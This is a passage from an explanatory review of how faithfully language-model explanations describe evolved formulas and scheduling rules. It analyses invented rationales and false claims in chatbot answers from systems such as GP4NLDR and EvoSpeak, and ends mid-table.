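# Do language models' plain-language explanations match the symbolic programs they describe?

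## What it means for an explanation to match a program

A symbolic program is a formula, decision rule, logic program or piece of code that a person can read step by step and a computer can run. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain such a program in plain English. Anyone who has the program can check the explanation by running the program and comparing the results. An explanation is faithful if its claims about what the program computes are true and it leaves out nothing that matters for the reader's purpose. A fluent explanation can be wrong or omit something important, and a reader who sees only the explanation will have trouble noticing.

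No human being wrote many of the programs that most need explaining. A search procedure produced them, and it left no comments.

### Formulas that come out of a search

Symbolic regression searches for an explicit formula that fits data. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its numbers. Symbolic regression looks for the form and the numbers together (Aldeia, 2025, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*), so the formula may contain ratios, products, sines or whatever else the user allowed. Physicists have used it to recover known laws from measurements. In medicine, it has produced a scoring equation, fitted to electronic health records, that predicts which patients' high blood pressure will resist treatment. More recently, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026, *SeqMaestro*) built it into a tool for biologists that fits several kinds of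 readable model to DNA and RNA sequences and turns the results into a written report.

The search usually uses genetic programming, which imitates breeding. The computer creates a population of random programs, runs each one on the data and scores its fitness, for example by the average squared error of its predictions. It then picks parents, often by tournament, in which it draws a small group at random and takes the best program. Crossover swaps a piece of one parent for a piece of another, and mutation makes a small random change. The computer scores the offspring, the better programs tend to stay in the population, and the cycle repeats until a stopping point, often a fixed number of generations. The same procedure can produce decision rules, such as a rule for which job a factory machine should take next.

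Genetic programming usually stores a program as an expression tree. Each leaf holds a number or an input variable, and each inner node applies an operation to the values of the nodes directly below it, so evaluation runs from the leaves up to the root. The tree for f = 2a − 0.5ab has a minus sign at its root. The left branch multiplies 2 by a, and the right branch multiplies 0.5 by a and b. With a = 3 and b = 2, the left branch gives 6 and the right branch gives 3, so the root returns 6 − 3 = 3.

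This process favors compact programs only if the user asks for them. Aldeia describes two long-standing problems, introns and bloat. Introns are parts of a model that don't affect its predictions, and bloat is growth in size without a matching gain in accuracy. Many searches now score size as well as error, but some unnecessary parts remain. An inert term is a part of the program's text that cannot change the output on the allowed inputs. For example, if b is never negative, adding min(b, 0), the smaller of b and zero, makes a formula longer without changing any output.

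### Why anyone wants a visible formula in words

Maddigan, Lensen and Xue (2024), in *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models*, give the main reasons for explaining a tree in plain language. Understanding what a tree or its variables mean can take expert knowledge of the domain. Developers, domain experts and lay users also need different vocabulary, and a chatbot can adapt to each of them and answer follow-up questions. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, point out that even fairly small expressions are hard to understand for domain experts without a strong mathematical background. Researchers in the field still usually measure interpretability by the size of the expression, which Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, criticise as resting on a vague notion.

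There is demand for plain-language explanations, but translating a formula into English loses the precision that made it attractive. According to Mayrhuber and colleagues, language models tend to paraphrase, round coefficients and leave out interaction terms, and the resulting explanations still sound right.

### Four questions that are easy to mix up

An explanation's faithfulness depends on whether it is true of the program and complete enough. Readers may also want to know whether the explanation sounds plausible and whether the program is a good model of the world, but neither affects faithfulness.

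The current distinction between faithfulness and plausibility comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) separates the two concepts further by defining plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation was faithful.

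Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their argument was about neural networks, and it is somewhat weaker for symbolic programs, since a person who doubts a sentence about a formula can test it by putting numbers into the formula. But a rater who only reads the explanation and scores it is measuring plausibility, even if the score is labeled faithfulness.

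An explanation can also be useful without matching how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists usefulness separately from faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model and would perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision.

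Completeness is harder to define than truth because it depends on how the explanation will be used. A doctor deciding which measurements to order may need only the names of the variables, while one calculating the score by hand needs every coefficient. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information by definition. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded standard. Symbolic programs do allow strictly faithful explanations. For example, "two times a, minus half of a times b" is perfectly faithful to f, though it explains very little. A graded standard is still the right one, since any text that does more than restate the formula has to drop or compress something.

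*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds the condition that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Vague explanations can easily fail this condition. For example, no run of any program could contradict "the formula balances several factors", so that explanation would pass every test while giving the reader no information.

An explanation can match a program even when the program is a poor model of the world. Mayrhuber and colleagues' formulas fitted one synthetic data set badly. Their R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, was between 0.12 and 0.30, where 1 is a perfect fit. The explanations came from Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and in 90% of 50 runs they still passed a numerical comparison with the formula.

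The opposite case is more misleading. On another data set, the search returned the product x₁x₂ every time, with an R² of 0.997, although the data came from √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²). A faithful explanation of the fitted formula describes the output as the product of two variables. A reader who takes that as an account of where the data came from will wrongly conclude that x₀ and x₃ play no part. *AutoSR* (2026) states more generally that neither low error nor a short expression establishes that a formula has the intended scientific meaning.

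It is a different and harder question whether a language model's stated reasoning reflects its own internal computation. Nobody can observe that computation directly, so researchers must rely on indirect tests, whose reliability Sun examines. Checking an explanation of a formula doesn't require such tests, because the formula shows the computation explicitly.

### What kinds of claim an explanation contains

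Explanations of programs mix six kinds of claim, and different evidence settles each. The examples below are all about f = 2a − 0.5ab.

| Kind of claim | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables matter | "b affects the output" | The program and the range of allowed inputs |
| Direction | "Raising a raises the output" | The program and the range of allowed inputs |
| Size | "Each extra unit of a adds 2" | The program; a claim about averages also needs data |
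| Interaction | "The effect of a depends on b" | The program and the range of allowed inputs |
| Conditions | "Once b passes 4, the effect of a reverses" | The program, run on both sides of the boundary |
| Purpose | "The b term is there to prevent overload" | The record of how the program came about, if anything does |

If the formula were just 2a, the direction claim would be true everywhere. The size of the effect would also be easy to state because, as Aldeia and de França note, one more unit of a variable in a linear model changes the prediction by that variable's coefficient. With the second term included, the formula is f = a(2 − 0.5b), so one more unit of a changes the output by 2 − 0.5b, which depends on b. This quantity is the partial effect of a, the derivative of f with respect to a.

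When b is 2, raising a from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. When b is 4, the output is zero whatever a is. When b is 6, raising a from 1 to 2 lowers the output from −1 to −2. The statement "Raising a raises the output" is therefore true only when b is below 4.

Leaving out the interaction as a technical detail would make the explainer's direction claim false. How wrong the explanation is depends on the inputs. If b can only lie between 0 and 3, the direction claim is true, but "each extra unit of a adds 2" is still wrong nearly everywhere, because the true figure falls from 2 to 0.5 over that range.

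When a model contains products or squares, the sign of a variable's coefficient does not reliably give the direction of its effect. Hao and Zhang (2014) show this in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, using a model with the term (X − 0.5)². When the term is expanded in X, the single-variable term has coefficient −1. If the same variable is measured from 0.5 instead of from zero, the coefficient is 0, and if it is measured from 1, the coefficient is +1, even though the model is the same in all three cases.

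The same thing happens to f. If c stands for b − 4, f becomes −0.5ac, with no separate term for a. If d stands for b − 6, f becomes −a − 0.5ad, with a minus sign in front of a. The original and these two forms are the same function, but a language model that works from the printed signs can describe the effect of a differently for each.

Hao and Zhang count a variable as important if its own coefficient, or the coefficient of any product containing it, is nonzero. No such shift of scale changes which variables are important under this definition. By this standard, b matters in f even though it has no term of its own. Conversely, b appears in the inert min(b, 0) but contributes nothing, so looking for a variable's name in the formula is a poor test of whether it matters.

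Checking a claim about an average effect requires the input data as well as the program. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) has a regression of pupils' reading scores on two other test scores, in which both variables have significant effects. Adding their interaction makes the separate effects insignificant, and measuring both variables from their means makes them significant again. The book resolves this with the average partial effect, which is the effect of a variable averaged over the data. For f, the average partial effect of a is 2 minus half the mean of b. If b averages 2, then "on average, raising a raises the output" is true, even if some inputs have b at 6, where raising a lowers the output. Without "on average" the sentence would be false, and a short summary is likely to leave those words out.

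Conditions are most common in decision trees, scheduling rules and ordinary code. Saveliev and colleagues observe that a decision tree may show a feature to be informative only in a particular sequence context. A summary that names the feature but omits the context turns a conditional statement into a general one, which is the same mistake as dropping b from f.

### Why purpose is different

Running a program can show what it does, but why it has its particular form is a separate question. For an evolved program, there may be no reason beyond its score. Crossover and mutation put its parts there at random, and selection kept the program because it scored well. Some parts may have survived only because they were in the same program as better ones.

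*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolved solutions scored well without doing what their designers intended. In one case, engineers tried GenProg, which repairs faulty software by genetic programming, on a broken sorting program. Their tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another project, the engineers limited how much processor time a program could use, and the search produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count toward the limit.

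An explanation that began "this program sorts its input" would have been false, although it would have accurately reported what the engineers wanted. Language models can easily make this mistake because names, comments and the task description all indicate what the program is meant to do.

Human programmers seldom write their reasons in the code. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, traced the reasons behind 63 changes to five open-source Java projects. They found them scattered across commit messages, issue reports and pull requests, and no single type of document contained them all. In one case the commit message gave only the goal, "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN is a feature of encrypted web connections). The reason, a fault in Android that could crash programs, was in a code comment and two issue reports.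 A language model given only the code must either omit reasons recorded elsewhere or guess them.

An invented rationale is a guessed reason for a program's form that comes from neither the program nor its record. Running the program will not expose an invented rationale, so it is harder to catch than a false claim, which the program contradicts. Maddigan and colleagues instructed their chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, to say why variables were important "in the context of the dataset". When asked about an evolved formula for Italian wines that contained the variable proline, the chatbot answered that proline is an amino acid in grapes that contributes to flavour and quality. That may well be true, but nothing in the formula supports or contradicts it.

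## A chatbot that explains evolved formulas for wine data (2024)

The chatbot that gave proline's role in flavour as its reason is part of GP4NLDR, a web dashboard that Maddigan and colleagues released in March 2024. They presented it as the first system to explain evolved trees with a large language model. The trees perform dimensionality reduction, compressing a table with many columns into a few new ones that are easier to plot and analyse. Each tree computes one new column, or dimension, from some of the original columns. Many other methods return only the compressed table, but a tree can also be applied to new data.

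The wine data set holds 13 chemical measurements for each of 178 Italian wines of three types. The search ran for 100 generations with 100 programs in each and produced two trees. The first was the flavanoid measurement, unchanged. The second combined proline, colour intensity and alcohol. To test how much information the trees kept, the group trained a standard classifier to tell the three types of wine apart. It was right 98.3% of the time with all 13 measurements and 93.3% of the time with only the two trees' outputs.

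### The prompt and the retrieval step

The dashboard starts each conversation by sending GPT-3.5 a long prompt. For the wine data, the prompt contained the names of the data set and its variables, a list of operators, the settings of the search, both formulas and both accuracy figures. It asked the model to explain why variables mattered in the context of the data set, to say which were important and which were less so, and to use about 80 words. The dashboard then asks the first question itself: "Provide an exciting summary of the results".

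Maddigan and colleagues kept the data out of the prompt, which they note helps with privacy. They also left out that the search had used rescaled measurements, and the rescaling affects what the formula means.

The second aid is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021 and covered the group's specialist terms poorly, so the store held papers about their methods. The search runs only if the question contains one of nine keywords, such as "gp-mal", "umap" or "tourn". The user's question about the second tree, "explain the 2nd dimension further", contains none of them, so the model answered from the prompt and its general knowledge.

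### What the wine formula computes

In ordinary notation, the second tree is:

sig(ReLU(proline − colour)) × ReLU(|−0.5951 − colour| + max(−0.8216, alcohol))

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The prompt defines sig as the sigmoid, whose standard form is 1/(1 + e^−x). It equals 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows.

The range of the inputs decides which parts of this formula do anything. The group scaled the measurements with MinMaxScaler, a tool from the Python library scikit-learn that by default maps a variable's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1. Lensen, Zhang and Xue (2020), in *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning*, used the same range for an earlier version of the method. On that scale, alcohol is never below −0.8216, so the max always returns alcohol. Colour is never negative, so |−0.5951 − colour| is always colour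 + 0.5951. The sum of the two is positive, so the outer ReLU never changes it. The formula therefore reduces to:

sig(max(0, proline − colour)) × (colour + alcohol + 0.5951)

Three of the tree's 14 nodes have no effect on its output: the outer ReLU, the max and the constant −0.8216. They remained even though the run used a form of bloat control that favours smaller trees when scores are tied. Such nodes can easily arise. In *Can Genetic Programming Do Manifold Learning Too?*, Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2019) drew the constants for the original method, GP-MaL, at random between −1 and 1. About half of these constants are negative, and the maximum of a negative constant and a scaled input is always the input.

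The inner ReLU does matter, because proline has no effect until its scaled value exceeds that of colour. A wine with a deeper colour therefore has a higher proline threshold. If scaled colour is 0.4 and scaled alcohol is 0.5, the output is 0.748 with scaled proline at either 0.2 or 0.3, but 0.895 with it at 0.8. Converted to the original units using the ranges listed by SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, colour is about 5.9, alcohol is about 13.0, and the proline threshold is about 839.

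Even above the threshold, raising proline can increase the output by at most 46%, because the first factor only ranges from 0.5 to 0.731. Alcohol has no threshold, and its effect can be larger. With colour at 0.4 and proline at 0.2, raising alcohol from its lowest value to its highest doubles the output, from 0.498 to 0.998.

Colour appears in both factors, so raising it can either raise or lower the output. More colour increases the second factor, but it also shrinks the gap between proline and colour, which can reduce the first. With alcohol at 1 and proline at 0.9, raising colour from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the output slightly, from 1.261 to 1.248, but raising it further to 1 increases the output to 1.298.

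Putting unscaled measurements into the formula gives a different function. Proline runs from 278 to 1,680 in the original units and colour from 1.2 to 13, so proline minus colour is always at least 265. The sigmoid of such a number is effectively 1, so the threshold disappears and proline no longer matters. The prompt did not mention the scaling, so it did not specify which of the two functions GPT-3.5 was supposed to explain.

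### What the chatbot answered

The chatbot's answer about the second dimension ran to six sentences. The table gives each one in shortened form.

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The expression includes proline, colour intensity and alcohol | The formula |
| They play "a crucial role" in determining the characteristics of the wines | Nothing; the formula takes characteristics of the wines as inputs and determines none of them |
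| Proline is an amino acid that contributes to flavour and quality | General knowledge about wine |
| Colour intensity reflects the concentration of pigments | General knowledge about wine |
| Alcohol affects taste, aroma and quality | General knowledge about wine |
| Therefore these variables are important in the context of the dataset | Nothing; this is an invented rationale |

Only the first statement is about the formula, and it is correct. The three facts about wine have nothing to do with the search, but the word "therefore" presents them as the reason the variables are important, which makes them an invented rationale.

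The record of the search shows that flavour and quality cannot be the reason. GP-MaL scores a set of trees by how well they preserve neighbourhoods. For each wine, it ranks the other wines by closeness, once using all the original measurements and once using only the new dimensions. The smaller the changes in rank, the better the score. The score does not use flavour or quality, and the data set does not record them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the 13 measurements and a label for the type of wine.

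The omissions are at least as serious. The answer leaves out the threshold, colour's double role, and the direction and size of every effect. It would fit any formula with the same three variables, including a plain sum. It lists the variables in the order they first appear in the printed formula, which a reader could easily mistake for an order of importance, with proline first.

The chatbot's answer about the first dimension had a similar gap. It said that the expression "includes" flavanoids and that they contribute to colour, flavour and antioxidant properties. The expression consists only of flavanoids. Saying "the first dimension is the flavanoid measurement" would have been shorter and completely faithful.

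Maddigan and colleagues published conversations about two more data sets. One has 34 features of patients with skin diseases. In that conversation, the chatbot's list of important features for one dimension included "a constant value", which is not a feature because it is the same for every patient. Other answers in the conversation were more careful. When the user asked about skin redness, which was in none of the three formulas, the chatbot said that this did not make it irrelevant, since other features might capture similar information.

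The other data set consists of small photographs of 20 objects, and its 1,024 features are pixels with names like f509. Here the chatbot gave no reasons based on the subject matter, and said that the importance of the features in the context of the dataset was "not explicitly mentioned". This suggests that the rationales in the wine conversation came from the variable names, although the two cases also differ in other ways, such as the size of the trees. Hiding the names of the wine variables and asking again would isolate the effect of the names.

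### How the group judged the answers

Maddigan and colleagues evaluated the answers by hand, checking statements about the formulas against the trees and discussing the quality of the other answers case by case. They did not count correct and incorrect statements or report a score, explaining that a first study of this kind had nothing to benchmark against. They left evaluation by users to future work.

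The group's check on the pixel data was loose. When asked for the ten most important features, the chatbot gave a list, and the group supported it by noting how often some of the pixels occurred in the trees and how near the top they were. Those observations are evidence only about the formula's text. A better test is to change a pixel's value and measure how much the output changes. The list also fits poorly with the chatbot's earlier summary, which had put two of the ten, f157 and f770, among the less important features.

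The group did take hallucination (a model's tendency to state made-up things as fact) seriously. When they asked the ordinary ChatGPT website what GP-MaL was, it answered "Generative Pretrained Transformer for Malicious Software" and discussed this convincingly. The dashboard's chatbot gave the correct name, Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning. The group concluded that their prompt and the retrieval step had generally dealt with the problem, but nobody had yet found a robust solution.

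Retrieval plausibly helps when the model lacks a fact that is in the stored papers, though one pair of answers is weak evidence. The wine answer, however, went wrong because the prompt included an instruction to explain why variables mattered but no information from which to work that out. Retrieval could have supplied a description of how GP-MaL scores trees if the question had contained a keyword, but not the threshold, which requires working through this particular formula on the right scale.

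A later paper from the same group, *Genetic Programming for Explainable Manifold Learning* (2024), addresses the difficulty by penalising complex trees during the search, so that there is less to explain. Other researchers have used language models to explain different kinds of program, such as the scheduling rules in *EvoSpeak* (2025). In 2026, Mayrhuber and colleagues were the first to measure numerically whether explanations match evolved formulas.

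### Answering by running the formula

Sweijen's master's thesis at Delft, *Talk to GP* (2024), took a different approach from GP4NLDR, which came out four months earlier. Sweijen objected that a chatbot that writes its own answers can make things up, so in the thesis's system, TalkToGP, the language model only translates the user's question into a command. Ordinary code then runs the command on the evolved formula and puts the result into a prewritten sentence or a chart.

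The design comes from TalkToModel, a system for classifiers that Slack, Krishna and colleagues described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022). TalkToModel uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Sweijen adapted it to formulas that predict numbers and added commands for examining the formulas themselves. One lists the variables in a formula. Another ranks parts of the formula's tree by how little the score changes without them, to help find inert terms. A third plots how the value of a chosen part of the tree changes with one variable while the others stay at their averages or at values the user sets.

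Such a plot would have shown the threshold in the wine formula, because the line for proline would stay flat until proline reached the value of colour and then rise. But a single plot would not show that the threshold depends on colour. To see that, the user would have to compare plots made at several values of colour, and so would need to suspect the interaction already.

Sweijen states that this design makes hallucinated answers impossible. This is true of the answer's content, but if the model mistranslates the question, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. Slack and colleagues measured how often the translation exactly matched the right command, using reworded questions about three data sets. T5-small, which TalkToGP later used, had an overall match rate of 50.5% to 66.8%. Its rate fell to 10.3% to 32.4% on questions that combined operations in ways absent from its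 training examples. The largest version of T5 reached 63.5% to 76.8% overall. These models are old and small, and Sweijen recommends replacing T5 with a stronger one.

Despite the translation errors, people did well with the original system. Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers answer questions about a diabetes model, using TalkToModel for some and a conventional dashboard for the others. Of the questions they completed, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The questions had known answers, so the study measured what people had correctly learned about the model as well as whether they liked the tool.

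The test of TalkToGP was weaker. Six people with genetic programming experience each picked the best of 12 formulas, once with TalkToGP and once with a simple programming notebook. They all said TalkToGP made the formulas easier to interpret, and most found it easier to use. They took longer with it, averaging 14 minutes 42 seconds against 10 minutes 19 seconds, which Sweijen attributes partly to unfamiliarity and partly to deeper analysis. The experiment did not check whether they understood the formulas correctly.

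Participants also expected to be able to ask anything, as with ChatGPT, but the chatbot supported only a fixed set of commands. It often replied "sorry I do not understand" and sometimes ran the wrong command. Sweijen suggests adding a button that passes unsupported questions to an unrestricted language model, with a warning that the answer may contain hallucinations. In the wine case, the language model would explain what proline is, while the code would answer questions about what proline does in the formula.

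## Explanations of evolved scheduling rules (2025–2026)

Unlike the wine formula's output, which a reader can interpret on its own, a scheduling rule's score matters only when a computer compares it with other candidates' scores. An explanation can therefore describe the scheduling rule's formula correctly and still reverse which candidates the rule favors.

A job shop is a workshop in which each job needs several operations, in a fixed order, on different machines. In dynamic flexible job shop scheduling, jobs keep arriving and an operation can often run on more than one machine. A routing rule picks a machine for a ready operation, and a sequencing rule picks the next operation for an idle machine. Both are dispatching rules, which are formulas the software uses to score every candidate. It then picks the candidate with the lowest or highest score, depending on how its programmers set it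 up.

*Investigation of Decision Making with Scheduling Rules Learned via Genetic Programming* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sequencing rule PT + NOR × W to show how much this setting matters. PT is the operation's processing time, NOR is the number of operations left in its job, and W is the job's weight, or importance.

| Operation | PT | NOR | W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
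| O2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 42 |
| O3 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 21 |

The machine takes O3, from the least important job, if the lowest score wins, and O2, from the most important job, if the highest score wins. "A larger weight raises the score" is true either way, but "important jobs go first" is true only if the highest score wins, which the formula does not specify.

### What the EvoSpeak experiments measured

Xu, Liu and Ong released *EvoSpeak* in October 2025. It uses ChatGPT 4.0 both before and after a genetic programming search. Before the search, ChatGPT reads existing rules and writes new ones for the starting population. Afterwards, it explains the best rule in plain language. The rules can use 13 variables:

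| Subject | Variables |
|---|---|
| Machine | NIQ (operations in its queue), WIQ (work in its queue), MWT (how long it has been waiting) |
| Operation | PT (processing time), NPT (median processing time of the next operation), OWT (how long it has been waiting) |
| Job | WKR (work remaining), NOR (operations remaining), rDD (time until the due date), SLACK (slack time), W (weight), TIS (time in the shop so far) |
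| Transport | TRANT (transport time) |

The experimental plan includes a qualitative assessment of the explanations for clarity, usefulness and "fidelity to the underlying logic", but the results contain no such assessment. Xu, Liu and Ong print one long answer from ChatGPT and state that such explanations help non-experts understand the rules. That answer is about rules supplied as input, not the best rule at the end of a search.

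The searches were tested thoroughly in simulations with ten machines and 5,000 jobs. Starting from ChatGPT's rules gave significantly better results than ordinary genetic programming in three of six single-objective scenarios, and similar results in the other three. This is evidence that ChatGPT can write useful starting rules, but it is little evidence of whether the explanations match the rules they describe.

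### A routing rule without slack

ChatGPT's answer sorts the input rules under headings and gives an example for each. Under the heading on slack and due dates, it cites a rule labelled i3, which it says "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". In ordinary notation, and without one redundant max, i3 multiplies three factors:

- the larger of PT and TRANT
- TRANT + WIQ + min(max(PT, TRANT), max(NPT + TRANT, NOR))
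- max(PT, min(WIQ, max(TRANT, NIQ)))

The rule contains TRANT, PT, NOR, NPT, WIQ and NIQ, but neither SLACK nor rDD, so the claim about slack is false. None of the four expressions printed in the answer contains either variable. Other rules in the input may have used them, but ChatGPT gave i3 as its example.

The prompt may have suggested the idea of slack. It listed what the variables meant and asked for rules that balance the time jobs spend in the shop against weighted tardiness, which is lateness multiplied by the job's weight. Slack is a natural quantity to use for that goal. If so, ChatGPT attributed to i3 what such a rule might be expected to do.

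For a different run, Xu, Liu and Ong counted how often each variable occurred in the best starting rules and found that ChatGPT's rules avoided SLACK and rDD. The same count on i3 would have revealed the error, because it gives zero for both variables.

A faithful account of i3 can be short. Longer transport, longer processing or more work in the queue never lowers a machine's score. When transport takes at least as long as processing, the middle factor becomes 2 × TRANT + WIQ, and NOR and NPT no longer affect the score.

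### Parts that cancel, and division by zero

The other printed rules contain parts that have no effect. One includes MWT + (NIQ − MWT), which equals NIQ. Another, labelled i4, includes min(NPT, W) × (NIQ − NIQ), which is always zero. An explainer that relies on the variable names may describe these parts as if they affected the result.

Rule i4 also contains NPT/NPT. In ordinary arithmetic this equals 1, except when NPT is zero, where it is undefined. Genetic programming systems usually use protected division, which returns a fixed number when the denominator is zero. In *EvoSpeak* that number is 1, so NPT/NPT is 1 for every input.

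Protected division can also produce sudden jumps. Another part of i4 is PT × WKR / (TRANT + NPT). When PT and WKR are both 50, this term equals 2,500 at a denominator of 1 and rises as the denominator shrinks towards zero, but at exactly zero it drops to 1. The statement "less transport time raises this term" is therefore true only while the denominator stays above zero.

ChatGPT's account of i4 is that it "balances waiting time, job weight, and remaining work". The variables for all three are in the rule, but the machine's waiting time, MWT, occurs only inside this part:

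min((MWT − W) × (max(MWT, WKR) + W + TIS), min(NPT, W) × (NIQ − NIQ))

The right-hand argument is always zero. When MWT is at least W, the left-hand argument is zero or more, so the whole part is zero. Weights in this shop are 1, 2 or 4, while processing times run from about 7 to 100, so i4 has the same value whether a machine has waited 5 time units or 500. ChatGPT also left out six other variables in the rule, and "balances" doesn't give a testable direction.

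Simplifying a rule before explaining it would remove many of these traps, but the simplification software must account for protected division. Ordinary algebra reduces PT × NIQ / NIQ to PT, but when the queue is empty, NIQ is zero and the program returns 1. An explanation of the simplified formula would be wrong about every machine with an empty queue.

Simplifying a rule doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. Zhu and colleagues reduced one of their evolved sequencing rules to a formula with three variables, WKR × (1/W − W/PT), where the lowest score is selected. They themselves read it as favoring operations with less work remaining (WKR), a higher weight (W) and a shorter processing time (PT). They are right about weight and processing time, but the rule favors less remaining work only when PT is greater than W². For two operations with weight 4 and processing time 8, the bracket equals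 −0.25. An operation with 100 units of work remaining then scores −25 and one with 200 scores −50, so the job with more work left is selected. Processing times in their shop ran from 1 to 99, so this can happen for any job of weight 4 whose operation takes less than 16.

They compared this rule with one evolved for a shop in which the highest score wins:

W³ / (WKR × PT × (WKR + WIQ))

They describe WIQ as a constant here, because all the candidates are waiting for the same machine and so share its value. But a shared value can still change the decision. Suppose two jobs have equal weight, the first with WKR and PT both at 30, the second with WKR at 60 and PT at 12. The rule picks the first job, which has less work remaining, if WIQ is 50, but the second if WIQ is 200. A shared value can safely be ignored only where it cannot change the ranking, for example when the rule simply adds it to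 every score.

### Idle machines and the missing convention

The shortest expression in ChatGPT's answer is MWT − W, with the explanation that it "prioritizes jobs on machines with higher idle time". As a complete rule, this could mean four different things.

| Type of rule | Lowest score wins | Highest score wins |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: one job, several machines | Picks the machine that has waited least | Picks the machine that has waited longest |
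| Sequencing: one machine, several jobs | Picks the job with the largest weight | Picks the job with the smallest weight |

ChatGPT's claim is true only of a routing rule in a shop where the highest score wins. In a sequencing rule, every candidate has the same MWT, so only the weight affects the choice. The expression also occurs inside i4, so it may be only part of a rule, and its effect would then depend on the rest of the rule.

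Xu, Liu and Ong don't state in their text whether the highest or lowest score takes priority. Their prompt explained how the rules operate, so ChatGPT may have had this information. Related work mostly suggests that the lowest score takes priority, as it does in *Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Lifelong Learning of Scheduling Rules with Surrogate-assisted Genetic Programming* (2026). In a later paper by EvoSpeak's lead author, *Genetic programming with advanced diverse partner selection for dynamic scheduling*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2026) state this only as a condition, beginning their explanation of an example rule with "If a smaller value represents a higher priority".

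The best clue is that i3 would favour distant, slow machines with long queues if the highest score won. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the input rules as high-performing, so the lowest score probably wins. In that case, the claim about idle machines is probably false, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

Another of ChatGPT's claims runs into trouble under either convention. It wrote that NIQ and WIQ ensure that machines with excessive workloads are "deprioritized" and that jobs in shorter queues go sooner. After simplification, its example is NIQ² / (A − B), where A and B stand for:

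- A = max(OWT + WKR, NIQ) / max(NIQ/W, MWT/NIQ)
- B = PT × (1 + MWT) − TIS + (OWT + NIQ − WIQ)/W

If the queue holds 2 operations with 30 units of work, MWT and OWT are zero, WKR is 100, W is 1, PT is 10 and TIS is 20, the score is 0.045. Doubling the number of operations raises it to 0.262, while doubling the work in the queue lowers it to 0.034. A machine therefore becomes more attractive with more queued work if the lowest score wins, or with more queued operations if the highest wins. If this is a sequencing rule, it doesn't choose between machines.

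### A check on names and signs

In *Scheduling That Speaks* (May 2026), Hu, Zhang and Baier suggested a low-effort check for explanations of this kind. The explanation may mention only concepts in the program, and every direction it gives must match the sign of the coefficient. They cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations in chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes on the way to its own answer. They write that applying such a check "is possible", but report no results from it.

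Their programs suit the check better than EvoSpeak's formulas do. Each one is a short list of conditions that chooses among standard dispatching rules, and each condition is a weighted sum of five concepts. Their printed example works as follows:

- If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST is above zero, use MWR, which picks the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST is above zero, use LOR, which picks the job with the fewest operations remaining.
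- Otherwise, use SPT, which picks the job whose next operation is shortest.

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how much machine loads, jobs' remaining times and operation times vary. Each of these three is the largest value minus the smallest, divided by the largest.

Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT-4.1 explain this program. It described four coefficients: AO encourages MWR, ST discourages MWR, AM encourages LOR and JD discourages LOR. This part of the explanation matches the program, which contains all four concepts with the same signs.

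The statement about JD is nevertheless false for some inputs. When LD and AM are 0.8, AO is 0.05 and ST is 0.5, raising JD from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the sum for MWR from 0.016 to −0.068. The program then switches from MWR to LOR, whose sum is 0.43 when JD is 0.2. More inequality in the remaining job times therefore leads to LOR in this case, even though JD has a negative coefficient in LOR's condition, because earlier lines of the program determine whether that condition is evaluated.

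ChatGPT-4.1 also called AO a "strong positive", apparently because its coefficient is 1.20. But each job's operations run in a fixed order, so at most one per job can be available at a time. In a problem with 15 machines and 15 operations per job, AO is at most 1/15 if its denominator counts every operation. It would then add at most 0.08 to the sum, whereas ST can subtract up to 1.84.

Its summary of the whole program adds that MWR applies when "resources are balanced". If that refers to machine loads, it is backwards, because LD has a positive coefficient and a high LD means that the loads are unequal, even though Hu and colleagues call it "machine load balance".

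Applying the check by hand to these claims and to EvoSpeak's gives the following results:

| Claim | Problem | Name check | Sign check |
|---|---|---|---|
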